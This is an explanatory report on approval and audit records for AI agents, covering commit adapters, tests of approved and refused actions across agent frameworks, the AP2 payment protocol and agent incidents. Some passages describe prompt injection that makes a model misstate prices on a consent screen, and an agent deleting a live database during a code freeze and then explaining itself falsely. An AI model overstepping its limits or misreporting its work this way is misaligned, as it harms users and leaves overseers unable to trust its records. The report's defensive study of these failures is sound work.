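The snapshot is the disclosure record. The system files each piece of evidence under its hash, so an altered test report would no longer match the hash it was filed under. The approval also refers to the versions of the *renderer* (the software that drew the screen) and the schema that lists the required evidence.

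The renderer's version matters because two versions can display the same evidence differently. One might show all 900 changed lines, while another shows the first 300 and hides the rest behind a link. The evidence would have the same hash in both cases. An auditor who knows which version Alice used can redraw her screen, provided somebody has kept a working copy of it.

Bernstein's *Approval cards* describes a simpler approach for short prompts. The software hashes every field on the card, and the approver's decision includes that hash. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) similarly uses one piece of content for both the display and the later check, so the two can't differ. All of these designs need an accurate display. If the agent could alter the screen without altering the snapshot, the record would not match what the reviewer saw. A trusted display matters in agent payments for the same reason.

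The snapshot can't contain evidence that Alice saw elsewhere. If a colleague told her in a chat that the change was safe, or she tried the new version on a test site, an auditor who replays the snapshot won't see that. The snapshot also doesn't show whether she scrolled to the end or opened the hidden lines.

Even a perfect copy of the screen doesn't prove that she understood it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke a rule that the user had stated. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions:

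| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's rules and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers approved a quarter to a third of the unsafe requests with the last two screens, even though a snapshot of either screen would prove that they had all the facts. The volunteers were unpaid and half of their requests were bad, so the rates probably don't carry over to an office where nearly every request is fine. The gap between the last two screens may be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. If the gap is real, the layout affects decisions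 even when the facts stay the same, which is another reason to store the renderer's version.

### When only half of it succeeds

The ledger and the outside system are separate, so one can succeed while the other fails. (Agent software can also lose an approval before it reaches the ledger, but then the adapter finds no entry and refuses to act.)

If the ledger has stored Alice's approval but the merge call fails, the adapter retries with an idempotency key derived from the hash of the approval record. This prevents duplicates only if the outside system honors such keys. If the supplier in the monitor example ignored the key, it would still ship 40 monitors, even though the ledger would show one valid approval.

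Until a retry succeeds, the ledger contains an approval for a merge that hasn't happened, so an auditor can't count approvals to find out how many changes went live. GitHub gives a similar warning about its separate jobs, where the ID that the agent receives for a request acknowledges "recording, not execution success".

The opposite failure is a merge that goes through with no ledger entry. This should be rare, because the adapter checks for an entry before it acts, but it could happen if the ledger lost an entry or somebody used a merge credential outside the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the workflow then block further actions on the same target or request a new review.

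Blocking seems safer, at least until somebody has checked the outside system. A new approval produces a new key, so the outside system would treat the next call as a new request. Repeating a merge is probably harmless because the code is already there, but repeating a purchase could order another 20 monitors.

The workflow also has to detect missing entries. If nobody attempts another action on the same target, the unrecorded merge could go unnoticed until an auditor checks GitHub's list of merges against the ledger.

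### Reusing an earlier approval

People who review the same request every day will want to approve it only once. The design allows this if the company's rules are the same version as before, the context matches, and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still good enough.

The context has to match exactly after software removes differences that don't matter, such as file order. For a merge, the context is the repository, the version of the rules, the changed lines and the results of the automated checks. If a test that passed last time fails today, the request goes back to a person.

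The system also writes a new ledger entry for each reused approval, rather than letting the adapter act on the old one directly. The entry contains the hashes of the current code and evidence and the earlier decision's position in the ledger, so an auditor can tell a reused approval from a fresh one and find its source, which they can't do from Claude Code's `config` label.

*Beyond Object Validation* (2026) also allows reuse only where an explicit policy permits it. It treats different kinds of approval as separate, so a reviewer who confirms that a report's formulas are right hasn't approved emailing it to a customer.

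An automatic rule can also replace the reviewer. For example, a company might merge changes without review if they affect only listed documentation files and pass every check. The company has to specify in advance which cases the rule covers, what its checks could miss and how to undo a mistake. A history of agreement with reviewers isn't enough to authorize a rule.

### The test on 271,035 past decisions

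Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed these records from three public datasets: 33,056 agent-written pull requests, 236,532 machine translations that people had edited for Wikipedia, and 1,447 writing suggestions. They call each record of a past decision a trace, which is unrelated to the spans that monitoring software collects.

The pull requests come from a collection in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) that covers activity up to August 1, 2025. The subset from popular repositories has 33,596 pull requests but only 28,875 review verdicts, so thousands have no verdict. For those, the "recorded decision" is presumably whether somebody merged the change, which is weaker evidence of review than a verdict.

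Of the 271,035 traces, 252,386 included the finished text or code, and all of these reproduced their recorded hashes. The finished text was present for 92.1% of the translations, and the other two datasets were complete. Matching the hashes is a fairly easy test, because the replay reads back stored content without rerunning anything. It shows that the content survived intact, but the replay didn't redraw any reviewer's screen.

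No trace came with proof of the reviewer's credentials. The researchers tested the software with made-up credentials, and it blocked missing, expired and unsuitable ones. The reuse figures below leave out the credential check, so the full design would probably have reused fewer approvals.

The researchers then went through the past decisions and counted how many reviews the system could have skipped, and how often its answer would have differed from the recorded one:

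| | Code merges | Translations | Writing suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews skipped through reuse | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreements, as a share of all decisions | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews skipped through reuse and automatic rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreements, as a share of all decisions | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| Disagreements, as a share of skipped reviews | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

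The writing suggestions had no automatic rule, so their figures don't change. A disagreement isn't always a mistake, because a translator may polish a sentence that was already good enough.

Part of the difference may come from what counts as the same context. For code, the match includes the changed lines. For translations, it includes the original passage and the two languages but not the machine's draft, and for writing, it includes the preceding text but not the suggestion. A reused approval for a translation or writing suggestion could therefore apply to words that nobody had reviewed. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that reuse is safe only if the match includes everything relevant to the decision or a separate check covers what it leaves out.

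The translation rule, which skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects that passed terminology and structure checks, did worst. About 63% of the decisions it added disagreed with the human ones. Since each ledger entry names the rule behind it, the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this rule. A keyword search suggested that some came from people smoothing awkward phrasing or moving phrases around, which the rule's checks couldn't detect. But the search explained only 13.8% of the disagreements, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

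The researchers tested the validator on 999 synthetic workflow plans. It accepted all the sound plans and rejected all those with a missing approval, the wrong type of approval, or an approval on only some of the routes. These results show that the validator handles the faults it was designed to catch, but not whether a real agent could get around the adapter.

They also didn't compare guarded commits with a live approval system. They suggest running the design alongside GitHub's existing protections on the same work and measuring, among other things, how long it takes to find out why a published change had to be reversed. They expect the design to add little for a company that already keeps its evidence snapshots, fixes its rules and records each reuse.

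## Testing whether approved work happens and refused work stops

A commit adapter can block an action that nobody approved, but it can't help if an approved action never reaches it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for both kinds of failure by giving agents approvals and refusals, then checking whether the approved work had happened and the refused work hadn't. They found ordinary reliability faults that needed no attacker. These arose in the model, in the harness, and in workflows that people had built around a model.

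### Two obligations

Suppose an online shop's agent asks to cancel orders A and B, and the reviewer approves A but refuses B. *Refusal safety* means that no refused effect occurs after the decision. Cancelling B is a breach even if the agent restores it a minute later. *Authorization completeness* means that the agent finishes, within a set number of turns, every approved action that is still possible and whose conditions still hold. An auditor has to start from the system the agent changed to find breaches of refusal safety, and from the approvals to find unfinished work.

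Deng and colleagues ran each case twice from the same starting data, once with Approve and once with Reject, because a program can easily complete approved actions or prevent refused ones without doing both. In their study, a program that did nothing prevented all 100 refused effects but completed none of the 100 approved actions. One that executed everything completed all 100 approved actions but also produced all 100 refused effects.

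They define the work still pending as

P = A_latest \ done

where A_latest is the set of actions that the latest decision authorizes, and "done" is the set that the shop's own data shows to be complete. If the reviewer withdraws the approval for A, it drops out of A_latest and the agent no longer owes it.

The researchers checked the shop's data because an agent can report a failed action as done or a completed action as failed. CrewAI, which makes a popular agent framework, lists fixes in its 2026 release notes for task failures that the software had recorded as successes. The opposite error appears in *HITL on latest 2.10.4*, a post on the user forum of n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. After an approval, the user's agent updated a Google spreadsheet, but the result never got back to the model, and the chat window showed "no item to return was found". A user who believed that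 message might repeat the request and cause a second update.

If an approved action was missing, the researchers tried it on a separate copy of the data. If it worked there, the agent could have done it.

### Seven unfinished approvals

For the tests of models, Deng and colleagues used the retail tools from τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer service tasks such as canceling orders and changing addresses. They wrote 100 cases, in some of which the agent had to remember an approval through several turns of other conversation. They also ran a larger set of approvals without matching refusals:

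| Model | Approved cases completed | Refused effects that occurred | Completed in the larger run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1,056 of 1,100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1,094 of 1,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1,082 of 1,100 |
| Total | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 3,232 of 3,300 |

In one of the seven failures, GPT-6.1-Sol had approval for two actions, completed one and asked again about the other. In another, it confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. In a third, it found that an exchange would change the price, told the customer and asked for confirmation, which is arguably what it should have done. Deng and colleagues count such cases as unfinished but keep them separate from clear omissions.

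When the model repeats its request, the conversation contains the approval, but there is no tool call for the second action, so there is no action or effect record. The agent's log contains no errors.

The zeros for refused effects are good but not conclusive, since a model with a true breach rate of up to about 3.7% could plausibly complete 100 cases with no breaches. The researchers also tested another 72 refusals with added complications, such as an urgent shipment or an older, broader consent in the chat history, and no refused effect occurred.

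The larger experiment compared five ways of presenting the approval. When the prompt included a ledger of what the reviewer had approved and what the agent had finished, the agents completed all 450 runs. Restating the exact scope of the approval raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on the same tasks, but Claude Haiku 5.5 completed only 144 with it. These comparisons cover just 30 tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The ledger seems worth keeping anyway, because an auditor can use it as a list of open approvals.

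### Approvals that survived a pause when the work didn't

The harness can also lose work after the model writes a correct tool call. To test this, the researchers kept the calls and decisions the same and varied how the software paused and resumed.

In CrewAI, a workflow can split into parallel branches and then wait for all of them at a join. If one branch needs approval, the software saves its state and stops until somebody answers. Version 1.15.37 recorded the approval but didn't schedule the approved step again if the pause had interrupted a join or a router (a step that chooses the next branch). It didn't run 336 of 672 approved actions, but it stopped all 672 refused ones, so a test that used only refusals would have given it a perfect score.

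An omission rate of exactly half suggests that the fault occurred every time in certain configurations, which made up half of the test. It doesn't mean CrewAI loses half of all approvals.

After the pause, the software still had the approval, the order data and the other branch's finished output, but it had lost the information that the join was waiting for the approved branch. According to CrewAI's documentation, its approval record contains the output shown to the person, their reply, the resulting outcome, the time, the name of the step and any extra data the developer adds. These fields cover the approval and part of the disclosure record, but none shows whether the step then ran, so the record would look the same whether the action was completed or lost.

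Deng and colleagues patched a copy of the software to restore the join's bookkeeping and process the remaining branches, and all 672 approved actions went through. They did both at once, so the result doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

It isn't clear whether CrewAI has fixed the fault. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) lists a related fix in version 1.15.41, on November 12, which keeps the outputs of earlier steps when a workflow resumes after human feedback, but no entry up to November 24 describes the lost join. Strands Agents has fixed a related fault, in which a join could resume while a parallel branch was still running. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) names *incomplete restoration* as one of three failure modes of agent harnesses.

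### Two approvals in one message

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) version 2.14.0 lost work in a different way, by carrying out only one of the agent's two approved cancellations when both approvals arrived together. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models. When the approvals arrived separately, ADK carried out both cancellations.

This left two requests, two approvals, one executed call and one canceled order. According to Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, each reply should include the ID of the request it answers, so an auditor can use that ID to find the approval with no matching action. An auditor who only checked that the conversation contained an approval and a cancellation would find nothing wrong. The feature is still experimental, and Google's list of known limitations includes two unsupported ways of storing sessions but doesn't mention combined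 replies. Until there is a fix, developers can have the application send each reply in its own message.

The researchers also replayed saved proposals in two other frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph. The proposals from GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each passed all 36 of these runs, so an agent can pause without losing an approved call.

### Stale approvals

An approval is stale if its conditions no longer hold or a later decision has replaced it. Deng and colleagues tested stale approvals with simulated banking tools in a third framework, Agno 3.1.12.

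In an invented example, an account holds $5,000 and the customer approves a $3,000 transfer as long as $1,000 stays in reserve. Before the agent resumes, another authorized payment of $2,000 settles. The transfer would now empty the account, so the approval no longer covers it. In the study, with each of the three models, the agent made such a transfer in all four runs where the balance had changed after approval.

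Here the approval, action and effect records all existed, and their amounts and recipients would match, so an auditor who compared only the amount and the recipient would pass the transfer. But the system didn't check the reserve at the moment of the transfer. To find that fault, the auditor would need the condition from the approval and the account's balance just before the transfer.

In another test, the agent resumed when the customer sent a message withdrawing approval for one transfer and approving a different one. Agno executed the old transfer before the agent processed the message, again in all four runs where the customer had first approved it. The conversation contained the withdrawal, but the stored confirmation still authorized the old transfer.

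Agno had already fixed a related fault by then. Since version 2.8.7, an approval applies to the right tool after the software saves and reloads its state, according to Agno's *HITL confirmations propagate to tool execution on deserialization* (2026). Even with this fix, the tool can still make a transfer the customer no longer wants.

One remedy is to treat an approval as new information instead of as permission to act. In *Faramesh* (2026), an approval updates the system's stored state, and the system then re-evaluates the action under the current policy and state. In the example, it would refuse the transfer because the reserve was too small. Another payment could still settle between this check and the transfer, so the check is safest inside the bank's own transaction.

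Approvals need version numbers because they can be withdrawn. Deng and colleagues give every decision a version number, and the harness could refuse any call whose approval isn't the latest version. For this to work, the application has to turn "don't send that, send this" into a new decision before anything else runs.

### Actions that don't wait for the answer

Deng and colleagues mostly found harnesses doing too little, but *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports the opposite problem. Khan tested six frameworks with small programs that logged when each effect occurred. Five can ask for approval before an action, and all five ran a parallel action while the approval was still pending.

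For example, an agent might propose a refund and an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way. Only the refund needs approval, so the harness holds it and sends the email, and then the manager refuses the refund. Whether this breaches refusal safety depends on what the manager thought the pause covered. Khan describes it as a mismatch between what the software does and what its documentation leads people to expect, without calling it a bug. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled after it did.

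Khan also found actions that ran twice. LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning, so anything the step did before asking for approval happens again when it resumes. That leaves one approval and two effects, as with the monitors. LangGraph's documentation mentions the restart, and CrewAI's *human feedback in flows* advises developers to make the code that handles a resumed workflow idempotent.

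An action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. But these faults may be rare in everyday use. On more natural τ-bench tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so no action ran in parallel with the approval. Khan's repair is a separate program that, like the commit adapter, works only if every action has to pass through it. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change.

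### Workflows that act after Reject

Many people build agents by connecting steps in a diagram, with little code. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. They found a human approval step before an outside action in only 167 of them (2.8%). They examined only the workflows' designs, so their results can't show whether the person's answer affects what happens next.

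Deng and colleagues ran the workflows to find out. They selected 100 public n8n workflows with approval paths they could interpret, and replaced the outside services with stand-ins that captured each request. After they removed workflows that didn't finish, didn't act even after Approve, or weren't comparable, 59 remained. After Reject, 55 stopped the action and four carried it out:

- One sent a response to a customer.
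- One queued a video for production.
- One published a social media post.
- One followed its rejection branch but set the request's status to "Approved".

The first three never checked the approver's answer, so the workflow continued after any reply. All four contain an approval step, so they would pass a review that checked only whether that step existed. Both the refusal and the effect could be recorded, and an auditor could find the fault by comparing them.

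The fourth workflow shows why a status field is weak evidence of a decision. The workflow's author had typed "Approved" into a step as fixed text, and that step ran even after a refusal, so the word showed only that the step had run. An auditor who counted approved rows would have counted the refused request as an approval, with no sign of a conflict. The false approval disappeared when the researchers changed the word to "Pending". A status field also typically holds only the latest value, so an update can erase earlier evidence. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) warns of a similar problem with the status "completed", which a workflow can reach without running its review step, even if no reviewer would have approved the decision.

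Other public templates handle this better. One n8n template sets the status to "Pending" before it requests approval and changes it only after checking the response. Another n8n template also logs each decision in a separate table, with the document's number and the email address of whoever acted. An auditor can compare that table with the status field and find a document marked "Approved" whose approver clicked "reject". But the same workflow writes both, so a mistake in reading the response could put the same wrong value in each. A record of the click from the web server or chat application that received it would be better evidence.

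### The first point where the records diverge

To diagnose a fault, Deng and colleagues compare four things: the decision, the tool call that the model generated, the call that the harness dispatched, and the effect in the changed system. They look for the earliest point where one of these departs from the decision. For the faults above, the comparison looks like this:

| Fault | Decision | Generated call | Dispatched call | Effect | What to repair |
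| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model asks again | Two actions approved | Only one | One | One | How the model keeps track of pending work |
| ADK, combined replies | Two cancellations approved | Two | Only one | One | How the harness processes replies |
| CrewAI, after a pause | Approved | Present | None | None | How the harness resumes a join |
| Agno, reserve | Approved if the reserve remains | Transfer | Sent although the reserve was too small | Transfer made | Checking conditions before dispatch |
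| n8n, status | Refused | None, because the workflow fixes the action | Update with "Approved" | Status "Approved" | The value in the rejection branch |

Checking only the effect wouldn't identify the cause of the failure. The shop ended up with one completed action where the reviewer had approved two, both when the model made another request and when ADK lost a reply. A better prompt might help with the first failure, but it wouldn't help with the second because the model had already written both calls.

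The harness therefore has to log generated and dispatched calls separately. If it logs only the calls it dispatches, an auditor can't tell whether the model never generated the second call or the harness dropped it.

The researchers tested the method on synthetic logs, where it identified the right layer for all 120 planted faults and raised no alarm on 20 clean logs. The faults came in six types chosen in advance, so the test checks the rules more than it checks performance in real investigations. A real run can also have several faults, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison after each repair.

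### Chosen cases and simulated services

None of these percentages is an estimate of how often the faults occur in practice. Deng and colleagues chose cases that were likely to cause trouble, and many of the runs repeat the same few tasks under different conditions. The CrewAI figures come from 42 shop tasks and the ADK result from three. The four faulty workflows are 6.8% of the 59, but the researchers picked the original 100 for their readable approval paths. Companies may also test their private workflows more carefully than people test public templates. All the effects took place in copies of data or in simulated services, which lack the delays and partial failures of real ones.

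The results are stronger as evidence of particular faults in particular versions of the software. Anyone with the same version can repeat the test, and the repairs that worked for CrewAI and the n8n status field help confirm the causes.

An organization can test its own agents the same way by running one Approve and one Reject for each approval step on a test copy of the system and checking what changed. A single Reject run would have exposed each of the four faulty workflows. The harness faults need more complex tests, with a pause in the middle of parallel work, two replies in one message, and a balance that changes before the agent resumes. Deng and colleagues also provide a tool that scans n8n workflows for rejection paths that never test the answer or that contain a fixed approval status. CrewAI published several releases in November alone, so results from an October test may not hold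 for the version now running. Between tests, a daily list of approvals that still have no effect after the normal delay would catch lost work while somebody can still do it.

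## Agent payments with signed mandates

When an agent buys from an outside shop, the shop and the payment companies also need to know what the user approved, and they have little reason to trust the agent's own log. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called *mandates* to state what the user authorized. The agent must present these mandates before anyone takes payment.

Google launched AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, replaced the original intent, cart and payment mandates with two types of mandate.

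### Five roles, two mandates

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles, though one company can play several of them:

- The *shopping agent* finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The *merchant* sets the final terms and fulfills the order.
- The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase.
- The *merchant payment processor* handles the payment for the merchant.
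- The *trusted surface* is the screen where the user sees the terms and consents.

The *Checkout Mandate* shows the merchant what the agent may buy. The *Payment Mandate* shows the credential provider, the processor and the card network how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which account. This split keeps the shopping list away from the payment companies. Each mandate can be *closed*, covering one specific purchase, or *open*, stating only the user's limits.

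A closed mandate signed for the user serves as the approval record and as part of the disclosure record. The merchant and the processor sign receipts, which are effect records from outside the agent's harness.

### A purchase with the user present

In one of the specification's examples, a user buys a pet rabbit for $150. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent puts the rabbit in a cart. The merchant writes the final terms into a checkout document and signs it. The hash of this document, the *checkout hash*, identifies the purchase from here on.
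2. The agent chooses one of the user's cards and drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain the checkout hash.
3. The trusted surface displays the terms. The user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token, a stand-in for the card details that works only for this purchase.
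5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the checkout hash with its current version of the cart and refuses if they differ.
6. The processor confirms that the Payment Mandate has the same checkout hash and takes the payment. It signs a Payment Receipt containing the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.
7. The merchant signs a Checkout Receipt containing the order number and the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate.

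The checkout hash is a stronger join key than the approval number in the monitor example, because an agent could omit the approval number, but the merchant must refuse a purchase without a matching hash. UCP, a shopping protocol that AP2 is designed to work with, also requires the Checkout Mandate to include the merchant's signature on the terms, so the signature from the buyer's side covers the merchant's signature too.

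A payment company could hash every likely cart until one matched, as with the tax numbers in the Consolidated Audit Trail. AP2 therefore requires the merchant to sign with a method that adds random data, which makes guessing impractical.

### Why a language model can't run the consent screen

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take over an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and allows a language model in any role except the trusted surface.

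Ordinary code can display the mandate's fields exactly on the screen where the user approves it. If a model drew that screen, text on a merchant's product page could lead the model to describe a $500 rabbit as costing $150. The user would consent to $150, the surface would sign a mandate for $500, and every later signature check would pass. The company that provides the agent must also keep any signing key it holds out of the agent's reach, so that the agent can't sign without showing the user the screen.

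The surface isn't necessarily independent of the agent, though. It can be part of the shopping agent's own app, as long as that part contains no model. The agent also still drafts the mandates. In the rabbit example, the agent's request contains the table for the screen and the mandates as separate objects, so a surface that didn't compare them could show one total and sign a mandate for another.

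*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of version 0.2, recommends that the surface sign only the exact data it displayed. Even then, the mandate has no field for the version of the software that drew the screen. A guarded commit would record that version.

### A purchase with the user absent

In another of the specification's examples, the user wants limited-edition gold sneakers and is willing to pay up to $200. The user approves open mandates on the trusted surface and leaves. The agent later finds the sneakers for $199. The purchase produces seven documents:

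| Document | Signer | What joins it to the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Checkout Mandate: one pair, women's size 9, from Demo Merchant | Trusted surface, for the user | The agent's public key |
| Open Payment Mandate: up to $200, to Demo Merchant | Trusted surface, for the user | The agent's public key and the hash of the open Checkout Mandate |
| Checkout document: one pair, $199 | Merchant | Its own hash, the checkout hash |
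| Closed Payment Mandate: $199 | Agent | The checkout hash and the hash of the open Payment Mandate |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Agent | The checkout hash and the hash of the open Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Receipt | Processor | The hash of the closed Payment Mandate |
| Checkout Receipt | Merchant | The hash of the closed Checkout Mandate |

The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates together and compares the $199 with the $200 limit before it issues a token. The merchant does the same for the item and its own name. If either doesn't recognize a type of limit, it must refuse. It can also ask for the user to come back and approve the final purchase.

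The open mandates contain the agent's public key, which protects them from theft because only the holder of the matching private key can close them. In the example, the open mandates expire after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest period that still lets the agent finish the task, but an agent waiting for a price to fall might need weeks.

### The dispute check

Suppose the user disputes the $199 charge a month later. Whoever investigates collects the mandates and receipts and makes five checks in order:

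1. Verify the Checkout Mandate as the merchant should have done, including the signatures, the link between the open and closed forms, and the limits.
2. Recompute the checkout hash from the merchant's signed document.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt contains the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate, using the checkout hash from the Checkout Mandate.
5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt contains the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

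If all five succeed, the documents count as evidence under AP2 of what the user and each role saw. The merchant saw the sneakers and the price. The payment companies saw the amount, the payee and the checkout hash, but no description of the item. The user saw only the limits, not the $199 checkout. The evidence is stronger in the rabbit example because the user approved the final terms.

For the user, "saw" is also inferred from a signature. AP2 allows signing on a user's behalf with either a credential that an outside issuer gave the user or a key belonging to the company that provides the agent, as in the sneaker example. With the company's key, if the user complains that the agent bought the wrong thing, the company vouching for the user's consent is also the one whose agent may be at fault.

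The result is reliable only if the software makes the comparisons correctly. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program called Tamarin to search models of four protocols for sequences of valid steps that break a security rule. Ten of the 17 cases they examined for AP2 were new findings. In one case, the AP2 library function that verifies payment mandates let a developer leave out the comparison with the final checkout.

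In another case, the library compared merchants by name and website when their ID fields were empty, so a different merchant that matched on both would pass as an approved one. The specification requires an ID, but some of its examples omit it. Jiang and colleagues tested models and library code and don't claim to have broken a live payment system.

### Verifiable Intent

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, would make the user's signature easier to trust. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, a card issuer signs a credential that links the user to a card for about a year, and the user then signs the agent's limits. The evidence of who consented would therefore start with the card issuer instead of the agent's provider.

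Mastercard has also contributed Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates the parties and Verifiable Intent as the layer that supplies evidence. Other payment protocols can also use Verifiable Intent.

Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 and planned to build it into its Agent Pay service within months (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). Verifiable Intent records the consumer's instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant, and shows each party only the details it needs. Mastercard's specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, is a draft, version 0.1.

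### Limits that don't match the request

AP2's introduction gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. AP2's standard limits cover item codes, quantities, merchants, payment methods, amounts and dates, but none can express "near the main stage". The agent could list the codes of acceptable tickets, but then a language model would decide which seats count as near.

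AP2 requires the agent to tell the user how it has interpreted the purchase request, so the user can catch mistakes before signing. The standard mandates have no field for the original request, so an auditor needs the agent's chat history to compare the tickets with what the user asked for.

The specification defines a maximum price as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. A program that followed the definition might reject that value or read it as about $1, while one that followed the example would allow up to $100.50.

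Aviv and colleagues showed how a dishonest merchant could exploit the translation. A user asked for a camera for at most $50. The merchant's misleading terms led the agent to request a limit of $80, which the user approved to allow for extra costs, and the merchant then charged $80. The dispute check would have passed because every signature was valid and the price was within the signed limit. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of AP2's first version, makes the general point that a valid signature doesn't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

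Aviv and colleagues ran the attack on a test system they built, because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 at the time of their analysis, which appeared in August 2026. They recommend that the surface show the exact maximum and reject any amount above the user's own limit. The surface would have to get that limit directly from the user, for instance by asking them to type it in. If it relied on the agent's account of the request, the same misleading terms could affect both the limit and the maximum.

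### Delivery and refunds

An AP2 receipt has a status of either success or error. The Checkout Receipt can include an order number. The Payment Receipt has a payment number and can include confirmation numbers from the processor and the network. Neither has a field for delivery, a return or a refund. AP2 also lacks the warehouse's count of what arrived, which is part of a three-way match.

The merchant's signed checkout for the sneakers mentions standard shipping and 30-day returns, so the user could prove that the merchant promised these terms. An investigator would have to look up the order and payment numbers in other systems to find out whether the sneakers arrived or the merchant paid a refund.

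*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol from the company SwarmSync.AI for disputes between agents, also starts from the premise that a valid set of cryptographic proofs doesn't show that the seller fulfilled the contract.

### Two orders under one open mandate

Suppose the manager in the monitor example had signed open mandates for 20 monitors at no more than $5,000 in total, and the agent got no reply to its first order. AP2 forbids the agent to close another mandate for the same purchase until it receives a signed rejection of the first. An agent that followed this rule would not order again, so the company would get one order or none.

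However, this rule depends on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The credential provider, the network and the processor may reject a second use, but the specification doesn't require them to. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this gap, which developers had already reported.

The quantity limit wouldn't catch the duplicate either, because the merchant compares each checkout with the mandate separately. A single checkout for 40 monitors would fail, but two checkouts for 20 would each pass. Both orders would also pass the dispute check. An auditor could find the duplicate by searching for closed mandates that contain the hash of the same open mandate.

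*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), which studied the first version of AP2, tested a verifier that marks each mandate as used. Its memory use depended on the peak number of simultaneous transactions and did not keep growing as past transactions accumulated. A single-use check therefore seems practical, at least for a company that can run it in one place.

Some open mandates are meant for repeated use, such as one payment a month within a total budget of $1,000. Somebody has to keep a running total and update it in the same step as checking each payment against the budget. Otherwise, if the agent has already spent $900, two simultaneous $80 payments could each pass and bring the total to $1,060. If the mandate allows cards from two credential providers, each provider might count only its own payments.

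### Keeping and finding the evidence

AP2 does not cover retaining or retrieving evidence. In a dispute over the sneakers, the card network might have the Payment Mandate but would need the Checkout Mandate from the merchant or the shopping agent. Either could have a reason to withhold it if it supported the other side. The specification suggests that a later version could let the network request the Checkout Mandate automatically, using the checkout hash as the key.

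Whoever stores the mandates must keep them in their original encoded form. If a database decodes a mandate and saves it with different spacing, the mandate's hash changes and no longer matches the receipt. Aviv and colleagues also warn that an investigator may need a record of which signing keys were valid at the time, and that privacy rules may require a company to delete the evidence. On a marketplace, the mandate might name only the marketplace, even if another business set the price and shipped the goods.

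Delegation from one shopping agent to another is also out of scope. If the user's agent hands the search for sneakers to a specialist agent, the specialist can't close the mandates with its own key, because they name the first agent's key. The first agent would have to sign, and the mandates wouldn't show that the specialist was involved unless the agents also kept a delegation chain, as a proposed Internet standard calls for.

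## Incidents in which the records were missing or disagreed

A signed mandate protects the buyer only if the merchant refuses to act without one. Coding agents deleted two companies' live databases, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026, and neither system required a person's approval. The people affected had to work out what had happened from chat messages, the provider's records and the agent's explanations, some of which were false.

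### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

On July 18, 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, posted that an AI agent had deleted his app's production database, the one with live data. He was building the app with Replit, a service in which users describe software to an agent that builds it. Before the deletion, he had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

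The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and Replit's software didn't enforce it. The agent could write to the live data because the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which SaaStr admits it hadn't expected.

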